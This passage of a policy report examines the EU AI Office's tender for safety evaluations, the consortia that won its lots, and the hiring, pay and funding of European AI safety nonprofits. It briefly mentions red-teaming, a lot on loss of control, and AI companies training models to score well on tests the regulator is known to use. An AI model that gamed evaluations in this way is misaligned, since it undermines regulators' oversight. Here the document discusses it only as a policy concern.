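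The Centre's report with RAND calls more broadly for a European plan for AGI. A government can accept that recommendation without committing to a particular law or budget.

The AI Preparedness Report is more specific, with twenty policy options for five possible futures. SaferAI also uses scenarios, but adds probabilities to estimate expected harm. The Centre's approach is useful when officials can't agree on a forecast, because they can still agree on a measure that would help whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. But it tends to favour cautious measures. An expensive programme that helps in only one of the five futures would do badly, even if that future were the most dangerous.

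The reports' uptake is hard to measure. The AI Preparedness Report's lead author presented it in Brussels, but a presentation doesn't show that a government has adopted any of its recommendations. Better evidence would be a budget or law that cites the report and includes one of its twenty options.

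## Evaluation contracts with the AI Office and the UK government

SaferAI and CeSIA both do paid work for the AI Office, and SaferAI has also won a small contract from the UK government. Such contracts are easier to trace than the influence of a policy report, because a public body pays a named supplier for specified work.

### What the AI Office wanted to buy

The AI Office's call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032 had a ceiling of €9.08 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due on 25 August 2025 (Werner, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025).

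The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, links the purchase to the AI Office's powers to monitor providers, evaluate models and order changes. The contractors provide technical support for this work, while the AI Office makes the decisions.

Five of the six lots each cover one type of systemic risk and involve largely the same tasks, though the scope varies. The contractor first holds several workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, which determine what the tests need to measure. The contractor then builds new evaluation tools that only the Commission will have, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing risks with these tests and a template for reporting the results.

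The AI Office can ask for more complex evaluations, such as red-teaming or uplift studies. The contractor also gives regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways to elicit a model's full capabilities.

A good reason to keep some tools private is that a public test's questions can end up in a model's training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A company could also train its model to do well on a test it knows the regulator will use. But outside researchers can't check whether a private test is any good.

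For the work on biological risks, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies such risks, will contribute ready-made tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that the existing tests miss, according to SecureBio (2026). It will also compare the models' results with those of human experts. To use invented figures, a seemingly mediocre score of 45 percent would be alarming if experienced virologists scored only 25 percent. The score would not show that a beginner could use the model to do the laboratory work. An uplift study would be better evidence of that.

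Lot 6 covers the software for running the tests. The AI Office wanted an interface for evaluating AI agents, support with cloud infrastructure, and a method for running many different benchmarks. Testing an agent takes much more than a list of questions, because the agent may need a browser or a simulated computer to work in.

### The winners

Most of what is known about the winners comes from their own announcements. FAR.AI leads the consortium for Lot 1, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consortium's subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and EquiStamp for engineering the evaluations. The work will take three years.

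SaferAI's part is governance and risk modelling. It has tested its method on cyberattacks. Attacks with biological or nuclear weapons are much rarer, so it will be harder to estimate how likely they would be without AI.

The cyber work went to a consortium led by Capgemini, a large French consultancy, with the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The work matches the subject of Lot 2. It is not known whether SaferAI bid for it.

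Segerie lists Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp as CeSIA's partners in Lot 4, which covers harmful manipulation. FAR.AI says it will also do red-teaming for this lot as a subcontractor. Segerie calls himself an "official evaluator" for the AI Office, which may suggest more authority than he has. The tender is for technical assistance, and there is no public sign that the Commission has appointed anyone from CeSIA as one of the independent experts who can evaluate models on its behalf.

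For loss of control, the Commission hired METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found the contracts in EU procurement records, which date the awards to late 2025. It also names EquiStamp, an American company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. These contracts are probably part of Lot 3, but the article doesn't give lot numbers, and EquiStamp's contract could be for its work on the other lots.

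Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) announced a project on sociotechnical risks, the subject of Lot 5. These risks are broad social harms such as discrimination or threats to free speech. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis, a consultancy, had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

| Lot | Subject | Ceiling | Known contractors |
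|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Probably Capgemini (lead), Wavestone and LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Probably METR and Epoch AI, perhaps EquiStamp |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | CeSIA, Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp; subcontractor FAR.AI |
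| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Probably Technopolis, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, with academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

The ceilings are the most the AI Office planned to pay. The winners have not published their prices, which may be lower.

Consultancies and established institutes did well in cybersecurity and sociotechnical risks, where they have sold similar services for years. The specialised AI safety groups won the work on weapons, manipulation and probably loss of control. Few such groups exist, and Christoph writes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. EquiStamp and FAR.AI each work on at least two lots. If either is short of engineers or makes a mistake in building its tests, the AI Office could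 have the same problem with several risks at once.

### American organisations in European public work

American organisations play a large part in these contracts. FAR.AI leads Lot 1, in which SaferAI appears to be the only member headquartered in the EU. METR and Epoch AI work on loss of control, and Transluce, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, works on manipulation.

The most likely reason is experience. According to The Irish Times, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Few European groups have had comparable contact with the companies the AI Office supervises. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But if the EU and the US use similar tests from SecureBio, they may overlook the same dangers.

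The Commission was stricter when it bought cloud services. Its tender, worth up to €180 million over six years, required every provider to reach a minimum level of "sovereignty", which included following EU law without extra technical measures by the customer, according to ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*. One winning consortium uses technology from a joint venture between Thales and Google Cloud, which the Commission defended by saying that non-European technology can meet the minimum level within a strict framework. The Commission's description of the AI safety tender mentions no minimum sovereignty level.

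If the Commission's staff can run, repair and update the tests themselves, it would matter little that an American supplier wrote them. It would matter more if the AI Office had to return to that supplier whenever a new model came out, particularly since the US government has opposed the Code of Practice. The software and cloud support in Lot 6 could reduce this dependence, but the public knows little about that lot.

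### Why small groups bid together

A bidder for an EU contract normally has to show that it has done similar work and is financially strong enough to complete the job. A tender like this one requires at least one substantial reference project. As a rough guide, an organisation with fewer than 15 people should find a partner, one with 15 to 50 may manage alone, and one with more than 50 that is over three years old can usually bid alone.

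By these standards, neither SaferAI nor CeSIA had much chance alone. CeSIA had fewer than ten employees and was about 17 months old when bids closed. In a joint bid, partners can usually count their experience and finances together. They normally share the risk too, so if one partner fails to deliver, the others have to do its work. A subcontractor avoids much of this risk but usually deals with the client through the lead partner.

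Paperwork is another obstacle for small nonprofits, which have to take a researcher or director away from other work to write a bid that may not win. Large consultancies have staff who write bids all year. This tender's deadline was also at the end of August, so bidders had to prepare over the summer.

Small groups would need partners even if the formal requirements were looser. Lot 1 requires people who can model risks, write biology tests, attack a model's safeguards and build reliable software. A team of seven is unlikely to have all these skills.

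### What the contracts may be worth

The full €1.8 million over three years would give the Lot 1 consortium €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 for each of its six organisations. The shares are unpublished and almost certainly unequal. If FAR.AI, the lead partner, took half and the other five split the rest equally, each of the five would get €60,000 a year.

The same calculation for Lot 4 gives €400,000 a year, or €80,000 for each of the five known organisations. These amounts might pay for about one specialist at SaferAI or CeSIA, which is useful to groups of this size, but other income has to cover most salaries. This is one reason grants remain important to groups with government contracts.

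The AI Office's whole tender is worth about €3 million a year over three years. If one specialist costs about €100,000 a year, this would pay for 30 people, compared with about 40 in the office's safety unit. The true number is probably lower because the contractors also have to pay for computing, test participants and administration. Even so, the AI Office gets considerable extra help without having to recruit anyone.

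### The UK's contract with SaferAI

On 2 October 2025 the British government awarded SaferAI £63,542.92 (a little over €70,000) to review the UK AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods. DSIT, the department responsible for the institute, issued the notice, *Justification* (2025).

The department received one tender and did not hold a competition. It cited an "absence of competition for technical reasons", meaning that only one supplier could do the work. The notice gives no further explanation. The claim is plausible, since few groups have published detailed methods for estimating AI risk. But GovAI, for instance, is British and works on similar questions, so it would have been useful to know why the department ruled out everyone else.

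The contract is small, but it is probably the best outside evidence of SaferAI's technical reputation, because the institute wanted a small Paris nonprofit to check its methods even though it was far better staffed than the AI Office. SaferAI could not have cited the contract in its bid to the AI Office, because that deadline had passed five weeks earlier, but it can cite it in future bids.

The review itself does not appear to be public. Nobody outside can therefore tell what SaferAI criticised or whether the institute changed anything.

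### Results since enforcement began

The contractors have published no results for the AI Office since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. This is not surprising, because at least two of the contracts run until 2028 or later, the work begins with workshops, and some of the finished tools will remain private. The contractors may have helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents, but there is no public evidence of this.

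The first reported tests of specific models by an EU body came from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office. In September 2026, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, Pisonero Hernández reports, so its findings could reach the people who enforce the Act.

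ENISA's experience shows that evaluators need more than good tests. It had access to Astra within about a week of the release, but it didn't get Mythos 5 until five months after Anthropic announced the Mythos model and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to provide access. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. The configuration matters because a model with strict safeguards may fail a task it could complete without them. The contractors' tests will have the same problem if the AI Office doesn't specify which version a company has to provide.

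The Commission may also build up its own testing. MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026) reports that a plan from July 2026 would create an EU capacity for evaluating advanced models and secure places to test them. Such a body could keep using the contractors' tools after 2028, but it might also replace some of the contractors.

### Contracting and advocacy

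A three-year contract makes it easier to employ someone than a series of short grants does. The workshops also give SaferAI and CeSIA much better access to the AI Office than a public consultation would. A group that comments on a draft may never hear what officials thought of its comments, but in a workshop it can find out immediately and explain what it meant.

The briefings may be just as influential. Whoever prepares one decides which incidents deserve attention and which studies are convincing. CeSIA campaigns for binding limits on AI, and the tender requires it to help inform the regulator about new risks. Its staff may be honest about the evidence and still give more space to whatever supports the campaign. Officials can reduce this problem by comparing briefings from different lots, since Capgemini and Technopolis have different interests from CeSIA.

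In return, the groups must accept limits on what they publish. SaferAI built its reputation on papers describing its methods and their faults, but it can't publish such papers about tools that are private to the Commission. If it learns that one of the AI Office's tests is weak, it may only be able to say so internally.

A contractor also has a reason to soften its criticism of a client, especially if it hopes to win the next tender. Both Paris groups still speak publicly. After the attack on Hugging Face, SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told The Next Web, "We got lucky this time", and warned against relying on luck in future. CeSIA signed the open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full.

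Neither statement is strong evidence of independence, because neither blames the AI Office. Stronger enforcement would probably bring the office more money and staff, and might bring its contractors more work. A contractor would show more independence by publicly accusing the AI Office of ignoring a dangerous result or using a poor test.

If the AI Office fined a provider partly because its model crossed a threshold from one of the workshops, the provider could object that a group campaigning for stricter rules had helped choose that threshold. The objection would be weaker if the AI Office had recorded its own reasons for the threshold and asked someone outside the consortium to review it.

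Some contractors also have close contact with the AI companies. In March 2026, CeSIA and FAR.AI, which had both already won AI Office work on manipulation, held a workshop on risk thresholds in London with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such meetings help contractors understand how companies make decisions, but the same people may discuss thresholds with a company and, soon after, with its regulator.

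The AI Office has begun to examine evaluators' independence, but mainly for evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July 2026, on what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. The Commission later published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The call expressly excluded the experts that the Commission may appoint under Article 92 and did not mention the contractors from the tender.

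A strict rule against working for both a company and the regulator could exclude groups such as METR, whose experience with companies is part of what makes them useful. A more practical rule would require contractors to disclose their work for companies and bar them from any case that involves a recent client. The AI Office could also publish which contractors campaign on the subject of their lot.

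## Whom the groups hire, how they select and what they pay

By March 2026, SaferAI was advertising for a scientist to do its share of the AI Office's contract on weapons. SaferAI's *Research Scientist* describes a post on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The scientist would split the routes from an AI model to a weapon into stages, run workshops with the AI Office, work out what benchmark scores mean for real-world risk, and brief officials on new models and threats. This is nearly everything SaferAI had agreed to do under the contract, so its share of the work depended heavily on one hire. The pay was $65,000 to $80,000 a year outside the United States, which fits the estimate that SaferAI's share of the contract would cover about one specialist.

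### Vacancies in 2025 and 2026

The table covers eleven posts advertised between November 2025 and August 2026. Most details come from the employers. The details for Arq and for SaferAI's risk modelling lead come from the Effective Altruism jobs board, whose AI-generated summaries may leave out requirements. Those for SaferAI's research engineer come from AI Safety Careers, another jobs board.

| Post and date | Duties | Background wanted | Place | Yearly pay |
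|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, EU policy advocate or lead, November 2025 | Legal research on general-purpose AI, support for enforcement | Master's in law or a related subject, at least 2 years' relevant experience, knowledge of EU politics | Brussels preferred | €75,000–135,000 |
| SaferAI, CBRN research scientist, March 2026 | Risk models, workshops and briefings for the AI Office | Significant research in AI, CBRN or both; ability to write papers | Paris or London preferred, remote possible | $65,000–80,000; up to $90,000 in the US |
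| SaferAI, research engineer, May 2026 | Putting AI companies' risk management into practice, evaluations, red-teaming | Not given | Paris or London | Not given |
| CeSIA, head of policy analysis, May 2026 | Public analysis, private briefings, managing a small team | Management experience, ideally a record of work on AI policy or safety | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK | Not given |
| CeSIA, head of communications or communications lead, May 2026 | Strategy, press relations, crisis communications | Fluent French and English | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK | Not given |
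| CeSIA, operations and executive associate, May 2026 | Supporting the leadership | Fluent French and English | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK | Not given |
| Arq, operations associate, closing June 2026 | Finance, personnel, compliance and IT | Experience of running operations, working French | Brussels, partly remote | €40,000–60,000 |
| SaferAI, risk modelling lead, June 2026 | Research agenda and methods for cyber, CBRN and loss of control | Not given | Paris, London, San Francisco or remote | Not given |
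| Pour Demain, adviser, policy track, August 2026 | Meetings with EU institutions, policy proposals | Professional experience in AI safety or governance, familiarity with the EU | Brussels | "Competitive" |
| Pour Demain, adviser, research track, August 2026 | Research on evaluation access, standards, incident reporting and verification | The same, ideally with hands-on work on evaluations or standards | Remote possible, with frequent trips to Brussels | "Competitive" |
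| Pour Demain, managing director, August 2026 | Leading the growth from 5 to more than 10 staff | Experience of managing about 5–10 people, some familiarity with AI safety | Brussels, or remote with regular time there | Negotiable |

Only three of the eleven posts listed a salary range. Four are clearly technical, three of them at SaferAI, which also sought a standards researcher and a governance researcher in 2026. Arq's other known vacancy was for an events associate, so in mid-2026 it was recruiting people to run the think tank rather than more researchers.

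None of CeSIA's three new posts is clearly technical, so Segerie, his existing colleagues or the other consortium members presumably do the risk modelling for its contract on harmful manipulation.

### Where the staff come from

Two of SaferAI's senior people came from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. One of them, Malcolm Murray, led research on corporate risk management and internal audit at Gartner, an American research and advisory company. According to Trends Group, he is also a chartered financial analyst and a "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good forecasting record. This experience is useful because his risk models rely on expert estimates.

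James Gealy was an engineer, in aviation according to Manifund, though the announcement of his interview on standards mentioned the space industry. Engineers in both industries have to show an inspector that they followed a procedure, and an AI standard has to make the same thing possible.

The groups get their machine learning knowledge from people like Henry Papadatos, who has a master's degree in robotics and data science. He did technical research on large language models before he joined SaferAI, according to his OECD profile. Before turning to AI safety, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA took a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning, applied machine learning to brain imaging as a research intern, and then spent about a year as chief technology officer of a start-up that built a search engine for scientific literature (Segerie).

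Few of the known staff are scientists in the fields where AI might do harm. SaferAI relied on outside volunteers for this expertise in its cyber risk models. The CBRN post was a chance to hire someone with such expertise, but SaferAI would also accept a candidate whose research was only in AI. That makes sense in a consortium where SecureBio and Nemesys Insights have the weapons expertise, but a modeller without it might not notice when an expert's estimate is odd.

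The policy staff don't all come from technology policy either. Chloé Touzet wrote her Oxford doctorate on tax measures for people with low incomes, then worked on employment and social affairs at the OECD, according to her OECD profile. In early 2025 SaferAI also had an adviser, Cornelia Kutterer, who had been Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs and so would know first-hand how a large technology company lobbies in Brussels.

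### Adam Gleave's assessment of SaferAI

Adam Gleave, who had his own budget for grants on Manifund, assessed SaferAI's team in early 2025. He thought the group had quickly become a reputable source on risk management and standards. But many of the staff were junior, including Siméon Campos, who was then in charge. Most of the senior staff came from neighbouring fields, such as aviation standards, risk management outside AI, and labour policy. Gleave thought the team had all the necessary skills between them, but that combining them would take "a high level of coordination".

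He also worried that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would strain management, especially as SaferAI was working on standards, ratings and policy advice at the same time. He still gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget.

Murray and Gealy came from other fields, but by 2026 Murray had led the work on nine cyber risk models and Gealy had helped bring a European standard on AI to the enquiry stage. Papadatos had more than a year's experience as managing director when he took over from Campos. SaferAI told applicants on an older recruiting page that it was "still at an early stage" and that any colleague could significantly shape it. In June 2026 it wanted a lead to set the agenda and methodological standards for its risk modelling, according to Effective Altruism.

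SaferAI's range of projects has changed less. Its leaders told Gleave they would try a more focused approach over the following six months. A year later, SaferAI described work on standards, company ratings, cyber risk models with several government AI safety institutes, CBRN models for the Commission, and research on loss of control. More of these projects now use the same risk modelling method, which should make them easier to coordinate. But if SaferAI fills its vacancies, its leaders will have more people to manage, so Gleave's concern about management probably still applies.

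### From application to offer

SaferAI's selection process for the CBRN post has four steps:

1. The candidate fills in an application form. SaferAI reads applications as they arrive and keeps the post open until it has found someone.
2. A screening call follows.
3. The candidate does a paid work test, then discusses their approach in an interview.
4. The candidate works with the team for three days in a paid work trial.

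SaferAI doesn't describe the test. A suitable one might give candidates a route to a biological attack and ask them to divide it into stages, estimate one stage and explain what evidence would change their mind. The interview afterwards is probably at least as informative as the written answer, because anyone can now get a competent draft from a language model, while a candidate who did the thinking can explain why they rejected another way of dividing up the attack.

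The trial shows how a candidate works with other people, which matters a lot in a team this small. It is also cheap compared with a salary. The middle of the salary range outside the US is $72,500, or about $315 a day over some 230 working days. If SaferAI pays at that rate, trials for three finalists cost about $2,800, or 4 percent of one year's salary.

The main drawback is for candidates with jobs, who have to take three days off and may have contracts that restrict paid work for anyone else. This favours people who are between jobs or finishing a fellowship. Three days are also too short to show whether someone will still be patient in their second year on a standards committee.

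Pour Demain starts with a form that it says takes five to ten minutes. Applicants for the adviser post give their years of experience in several areas and their most relevant previous role, and name two or three thinkers who have influenced their views on AI. They also have to say which two organisations, other than Pour Demain, they would fund with $1 million to strengthen AI governance.

The funding question quickly shows whether an applicant knows the field and has opinions about what works. But it is much easier for people who already have contacts in the field. A good evaluation engineer from a car company might not be able to name two such organisations. Applicants can also mention anyone who recommended them, which gives insiders another small advantage. Pour Demain encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every essential requirement.

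The Future of Life Institute asked applicants for a CV and up to 300 words on a time they had contributed to policy, including what they did and its effect. This is a sensible question for hiring an advocate, but someone who has only done technical work would have little to write.

### Visas and languages

Pour Demain can't sponsor a visa for the adviser's post, so candidates must already have the right to work in Belgium or, depending on the arrangement, elsewhere in the EU. The Future of Life Institute also required the right to work in the EU. CeSIA lets people work from Paris or elsewhere in the EU or the UK, but its announcement does not mention visas.

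SaferAI is the most flexible about location. It prefers people who will move to France or the UK, where it was about to open an office in London, but will consider strong candidates who work remotely from anywhere. Its CBRN advert does not mention visa sponsorship either, so a candidate from outside Europe who gets the job may still find it hard to move to Paris.

Researchers can usually manage with English. SaferAI does not require French for the CBRN post, nor does CeSIA for its head of policy analysis, and Pour Demain regards French or German as a plus. But CeSIA wanted fluent French for its operations and communications posts, and Arq wanted working French for its operations associate, who would deal with Belgian paperwork and suppliers. So a foreigner who doesn't speak French has a better chance at these groups with technical skills than with general administrative experience.

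### The Talos Fellowship and ML4Good

The Talos Fellowship trains people for careers in European AI policy. It begins with eight weeks of online reading, guest speakers and a policy brief. Fellows then spend a week in Brussels, and some go on to a paid placement of four to six months, according to the Effective Altruism listing from April 2026. Applicants need an undergraduate degree, and the programme strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the jobs it leads to are open only to them.

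The week-long summit in Brussels is partly training and partly a chance to meet future employers. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes workshops on the EU policy cycle and pitching new policies, and talks by people from the AI Office and the Future of Life Institute. The group finished the week at Place du Luxembourg, where people who work in EU policy meet for drinks. According to Opportunities for Youth (2026), the autumn 2026 summit ran from 3 to 9 October, and fellows could keep a full-time job alongside the programme.

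Talos Network, which runs the fellowship, says it trains about 50 people a year. It also says that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70 percent) moved into jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. The early intakes must have been smaller, since 50 people a year would have produced far more than 83 alumni. According to Talos, a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations' hiring needs ranked it second in the world as a source of policy staff.

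The placement rate doesn't show how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway. Nobody knows that number, but if it were half of the 58, for example, the programme would have made the difference for 29 of the 83, or 35 percent. A reader of Talos's appeal for donations also questioned whether its fellows do more to reduce AI risk than the people employers would otherwise have hired.

For his independent analysis, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, 62 of them from Talos. Twelve of the 62 (19 percent) did another fellowship after Talos, compared with 11 percent across all nine, so for a sizeable minority Talos was one of several steps towards a permanent job. Clay also estimated that about 80 percent of alumni of all nine fellowships still worked in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and without a formal definition, and several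 readers were surprised that the figure was so high.

Talos lists SaferAI, Pour Demain, the Centre for Future Generations, The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute among its hosts. In October 2025 the Centre took three fellows, and Talos paid for their placements. One had a technical background in machine learning, another had studied economics and public policy, and the third had measured how well people resist misinformation (Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025)). A host gets several months of work without paying a salary, and can see how someone performs for much longer than SaferAI's three days. The Future of Life Institute also funds Talos, and published a grant of $129,000 in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026)).

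The fellowship has mostly produced junior staff. Talos Network says the organisations that take its fellows see the lack of experienced people as a major bottleneck, which fits what Gleave saw at SaferAI. Talos therefore started a programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience. It puts the cost of a twelve-month senior placement at €50,000, compared with €20,000 for a six-month junior placement.

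Pour Demain's recruiting also suggests that experienced managers are hard to find. In January 2026, it offered its AI programme lead a salary within an "egalitarian pay structure". In August, it told candidates for managing director that it might match or exceed their previous salary, even if this went beyond its normal policy.

ML4Good is shorter and reaches more people. ML4Good (2026) announced four European camps for September and October, each lasting eight days and taking about 20 people. Two were technical, and two covered governance and strategy. Teaching, meals and accommodation are free, but participants normally pay for their own travel. According to CeSIA, ML4Good trains about 250 people a year worldwide.

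The governance camps take people with no technical background. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian project manager living in Germany who had learnt about AI safety from books, articles and podcasts. The manager wanted to see whether the arguments about AI risk held up in discussion with people who take them seriously.

ML4Good says former participants work at the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Segerie claims hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, which is possible with 250 participants a year. The list of employers doesn't show how likely the camp is to lead to a job. Applicants must already have taken a first step, such as a course or extensive reading, so some would have entered the field without the camp.

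People who can't easily get permission to work in the EU can also apply in London. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered £12,000, help with travel, and sponsorship for three-month work visas.

### Leaving for the AI Office, other nonprofits or AI companies

In the best-documented departures, staff left the Centre for Future Generations for Arq and continued to do much the same work. Staff with technical skills could move to very different jobs, because larger employers want the skills these groups teach.

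The AI Office is an obvious destination for staff who leave these groups. In the European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026), the department that includes the Office advertised for contract staff to work on AI, with a deadline of 8 September 2026. The notice doesn't give the number of posts or the pay, but it supports a less reliable press report of a call with the same deadline. Pour Demain says the AI Office's hiring round was for more than 40 posts and claims that its own research and advocacy contributed to it. Pour Demain may lose people it needs if some of its staff apply.

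Contract staff usually get fixed-term contracts and can stay for up to six years, according to the European Commission's *Policy Officer in DG RTD* (2026). Many will therefore need another job eventually. The nonprofits could benefit from hiring them, since a former official knows how the AI Office decides which evidence to believe.

The UK AI Security Institute competes for people with SaferAI's speciality. Effective Altruism's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advertised posts in London for people to develop threat models and safeguards for AI agents. SaferAI reviewed the institute's risk assessment methods under its British contract, so people at the institute probably know some of SaferAI's staff. SaferAI's new London office will also bring more of them close enough to work at the institute. In Europe, the think tank interface has looked for policy researchers who can evaluate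 advanced AI systems.

For a rough comparison of pay, the table converts dollars at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. All figures are before tax.

| Employer and post | Date | Advertised pay | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arq, operations associate, Brussels | June 2026 | €40,000–60,000 | €40,000–60,000 |
| SaferAI, CBRN research scientist, outside the US | March 2026 | $65,000–80,000 | €57,000–70,000 |
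| SaferAI, the same post in the US | March 2026 | $65,000–90,000 | €57,000–78,000 |
| AI Office, range of posts | Autumn 2025 | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed | €48,000–104,000 |
| General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, chief of staff, Paris | May 2026 | €65,000–95,000 | €65,000–95,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, EU policy post | November 2025 | €75,000–135,000 | €75,000–135,000 |
| Institute for Law & AI, EU law scholar, one year | Undated | €90,000–155,000 | €90,000–155,000 |
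| US nonprofit, senior specialist in AI risk assessment | Undated | $140,000–220,000 | €122,000–191,000 |
| AI company, safety researcher, San Francisco | August 2026 | $350,000–475,000 | €304,000–413,000 |

The Paris salary comes from AI Safety Careers, the legal scholar's from LawAI, and the AI Office's range from Transformer. The American nonprofit's pay comes from Working Nomads' *Senior Technical Specialist*, and the AI company's from Voice AI Space.

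The fairest comparison is between the American nonprofit's salary range and SaferAI's American range, because both are for nonprofit work on AI risk in the same country. The American nonprofit offers more than twice as much. Part of the difference must be due to seniority, since its post is for a senior specialist. SaferAI's risk modelling lead would be a better match, but the salary for that post is unknown.

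More surprisingly, a scientist in Paris at the top of SaferAI's range earns less than an EU policy advocate at the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's, as long as a euro is worth more than about $1.07. SaferAI also offers health insurance, a retirement plan, half the cost of commuting and up to $2,000 a year for equipment and similar expenses, but these would not close the gap with the middle of the institute's range. It isn't clear why legal and policy work should pay better than technical work in a field that is short of technical people. The difference may depend more on the employers' budgets than on the skills they are hiring for.

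Tax makes the AI Office more attractive than the table suggests. At hypothetical tax rates of 15 percent for an EU official and 35 percent for a nonprofit employee, a salary of €65,000 would leave the official with €55,250 and the employee with €42,250. The nonprofit would have to pay €85,000 to match the official's after-tax income.

AI companies pay far more than the other employers in the table. The safety researcher's salary range is more than five times SaferAI's, and the company also sponsors visas. The job requires experience in attacking models and in AI safety research, so a typical policy adviser would not qualify, but someone who has spent two years building evaluations might. San Francisco's high rents are not enough to explain a difference of that size.

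Clay estimated that about 30 people in his dataset, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies, not counting those on safety teams. The total who joined AI companies must therefore be higher. The dataset covers people from nine fellowships, most of them outside the EU's policy world, and provides little evidence of how many experienced staff leave groups such as SaferAI.

SaferAI's CBRN scientist will help the AI Office set priorities for tests that only the Commission is supposed to have. An AI company that later hired this scientist would gain someone who knows how the regulator plans to test its models. The Commission could require a waiting period before contractors' staff can join a provider, but a nonprofit that pays €70,000 might then find it even harder to recruit.

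### An engineer applies for three posts

Suppose an EU citizen who has worked for three years as a machine learning engineer at a software company applies for SaferAI's CBRN post, Pour Demain's research track and the Future of Life Institute's policy post. She speaks fluent English, has no law degree and has never worked on policy or AI safety. How would she do in each application?

She has a chance at SaferAI. The group accepts research in AI or in CBRN, so she doesn't need to be a biologist, but her work has to count as research. If she has mostly connected existing models to a company's products, she may not get past the screening call. She can make a reasonable case if she has designed experiments, analysed the results statistically and written them up, and the paid test would let her show that she can do the work. She would probably still lose to a candidate who has already modelled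 risks or published on biosecurity.

Pour Demain's research track looks technical enough for her, but she doesn't meet two of its essential requirements: professional experience in AI safety or governance, and familiarity with EU institutions. Hands-on work with evaluations is desired but not required. Pour Demain encourages people to apply anyway, so she could do that and mention any testing of models in her current job. She would have little to write where the form asks for her most relevant role in AI safety policy.

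The Future of Life Institute would almost certainly reject her despite her technical knowledge, because she lacks the degree it required and could not describe a contribution to policy.

A training programme would help her most with Pour Demain. She could attend one of ML4Good's technical camps during her holidays and do the first part of the Talos Fellowship while keeping her job. A placement would then give her some of the professional experience she lacks. If the whole €20,000 that Talos budgets for six months went to her as salary, she would earn about €3,300 a month. Assuming she earns €60,000 a year now, she would lose at least €10,000 in pay during the placement, with no guarantee of a job afterwards.

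It would make sense for her to apply to SaferAI before giving up that income. The research engineer's post might suit her even better than the CBRN one, since it involves evaluations and red-teaming. If she were an Indian citizen without the right to work in the EU, the jobs at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute would be closed to her, leaving only a remote job with SaferAI.

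## Who pays: American philanthropy and other funders

Contracts with the AI Office may pay for about one specialist each at SaferAI and CeSIA. Donations cover much of the rest, and some of the donors are American. Public records almost always lack either the donors' names or the amounts, so the American share cannot be calculated from them.

### The known donors

SaferAI's largest known grant comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, evaluators who advise him on his donations recommended $311,000 for SaferAI. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about €270,000, or roughly four years' pay for a scientist in the middle of SaferAI's advertised range, before the employer's costs. The announcement also lists recommendations of $336,000 for The Future Society and $328,000 for AI Standards Lab and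 its partner, Holtman Systems Research. It doesn't list CeSIA, the Centre for Future Generations or Pour Demain, but it covers most of the round, not all of it.

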